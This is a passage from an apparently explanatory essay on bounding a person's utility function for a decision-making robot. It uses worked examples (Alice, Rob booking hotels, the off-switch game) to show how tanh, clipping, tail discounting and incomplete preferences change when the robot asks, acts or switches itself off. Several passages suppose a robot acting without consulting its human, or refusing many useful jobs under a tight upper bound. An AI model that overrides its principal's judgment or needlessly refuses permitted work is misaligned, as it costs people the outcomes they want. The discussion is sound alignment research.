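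Suppose Alice's true utilities for three outcomes are 0, 1 and 3. She prefers a gamble with equal chances of 3 and 0 to a certain 1, because the gamble's expected utility is 1.5. If the designer applies tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, the utilities become 0, 0.76 and 0.995. The gamble's expected utility is now 0.50, less than the 0.76 from the certain outcome, so the robot picks the certain outcome and Alice loses 0.5 on average by her own standards. The bound makes the robot act for a more cautious person than Alice. She would take the gamble at any chance of winning above 33%, but the robot would take it only above 77%.

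With losses, the imaginary person takes more risks than Alice. Alice would rather lose 1 for certain than take a 50% chance of losing 3. After tanh, the certain loss is worth −0.76 and the gamble −0.50, so the robot gambles. Squashing both ends of a utility function therefore makes the robot careful about gains but careless about large losses.

The distortion depends on the scale. If the designer uses K × tanh(u/K) instead, a larger K keeps the curve nearly straight over a wider range. At K = 10, the certain 1 becomes 0.997 and the gamble 1.46, so the robot agrees with Alice again. In this example it agrees with her whenever K is above about 2.1. Clipping at −3 and 3 would also preserve all these choices, but the robot would be indifferent between an outcome worth 3 and one worth 300.

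The harm comes from choices the robot makes without the human, so letting her decide can remove some of it. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of being worth 3 to her and a 70% chance of being worth −1. Its average value is 0.2, but applying tanh to each value lowers the average to −0.23, so a robot that could not ask her would switch itself off. If the robot can ask her, and she knows which case she is in and makes no mistakes, it asks, as it would without tanh. Tanh does not change which outcomes are better than nothing, and her answer reflects her real preferences.

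### Choosing the limits

The gambles that measure a person's utility can also measure its bounds. The upper bound comes from the smallest chance of a prize, however large, for which she would give up a certain gain with utility 1. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, her upper bound is 1,000. The lower bound comes from the smallest risk of the worst possible disaster that she would accept a certain loss of 1 to remove. If that risk is 1 in 100,000, her lower bound is −100,000. These questions are hard to answer well because, as Beckstead and Thomas note, people struggle to grasp arbitrarily large payoffs, and doubts about whether the offer is genuine may influence their answers.

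Setting the limits too tight makes very different outcomes count the same. Suppose Alice's utility is −40 for food poisoning and −100,000 for death, and a designer clips her losses at −40. Rob has to choose between a hotel with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal fire and one with a 1 in 500 risk of food poisoning. With clipping, the fire risk counts as −0.04 and the food poisoning risk as −0.08, so Rob books the hotel with the fire risk. Without clipping, the fire risk counts as −100, and he would book the other hotel.

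If the robot's beliefs are accurate, the loss from clipping is at most the average amount by which the human's best option exceeds the ceiling, plus the average amount by which the robot's choice falls below the floor. In the fire example, this limit is about 100. If a hotel really offers a one in a million chance of a utility of 10⁹ and the ceiling is 60, she could lose about 1,000. If the robot is wrong and the hotel offers no such chance, she loses nothing from the ceiling, which keeps the robot's false belief from overriding her judgment.

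The wider the limits on utility, the more an error in the robot's beliefs can distort its estimates of expected utility. Alice's answers imply a range of 101,000. If the robot's beliefs are off by 0.01 in total variation, each estimate can be off by as much as 1,010. Keeping that error to 1 would require a range of no more than 100, which is too narrow to represent her fear of death.

The two limits need not be equally far from zero. A designer who worries more about a robot acting without asking than about it switching itself off can set the upper limit close to zero and the lower limit far below it. The robot can then rate death as worse than food poisoning, but it will also refuse many useful jobs because something might go badly wrong. Choices with stakes beyond the limits should be left to the human, because clipping removes the differences between them.

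### Other ways to tame extreme stakes

A designer can leave the human's utility unchanged and instead give the robot beliefs in which probability falls quickly as outcomes become more extreme. One reason to do this, proposed by Robin Hanson, is that few people can be in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of others. A claim that someone is in that position should therefore start with a very low probability. If a claim to affect N people starts with probability 1/N, raising N no longer makes it more persuasive. But as Yudkowsky has pointed out, the robot would then reject some theories despite overwhelming evidence. It would take evidence as strong as correctly predicting about 100 coin tosses in a row to make a claim to affect 10³⁰ people as likely as not, and for large enough numbers no one could collect enough evidence.

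The robot could also ignore tiny probabilities. The simplest version of this rule depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas fix this with tail discounting, which sets aside the very best and very worst results of each option, up to a fixed total probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, Rob would disregard a one in a million chance of a life-changing hotel. But a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize would still be better than any certain gain. Near the threshold, the rule is more extreme than bounded utility, because saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it.

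Incomplete preferences can make a person cautious in a different way. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) describes Truman Bewley's 1986 proposal, in which a person may be unable to compare some pairs of options. She keeps to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution she considers possible.

Suppose Rob thinks the chance that a hotel is worth 10⁹ to Alice is between zero and one in a million, and that she gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. At zero, asking is worth 17.7 and booking is worth 10, but at one in a million booking is worth slightly more than asking, as in the off-switch game. Neither option is better across the whole range, so if asking is the status quo, Rob asks. Rob would still ask however much the hotel might be worth, because the range would still include zero, where asking is better.

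This rule works without a bound, but it does not answer Christiano's proof, which does not require Alice to be able to compare everything. She avoids the proof's conclusion only if she cannot compare some of the prizes on the list with a coin toss for the next one, or if she gives up dominance. The rule also depends heavily on what counts as the status quo. If Rob already books hotels for Alice automatically, the same reasoning leads it to keep booking them without asking.
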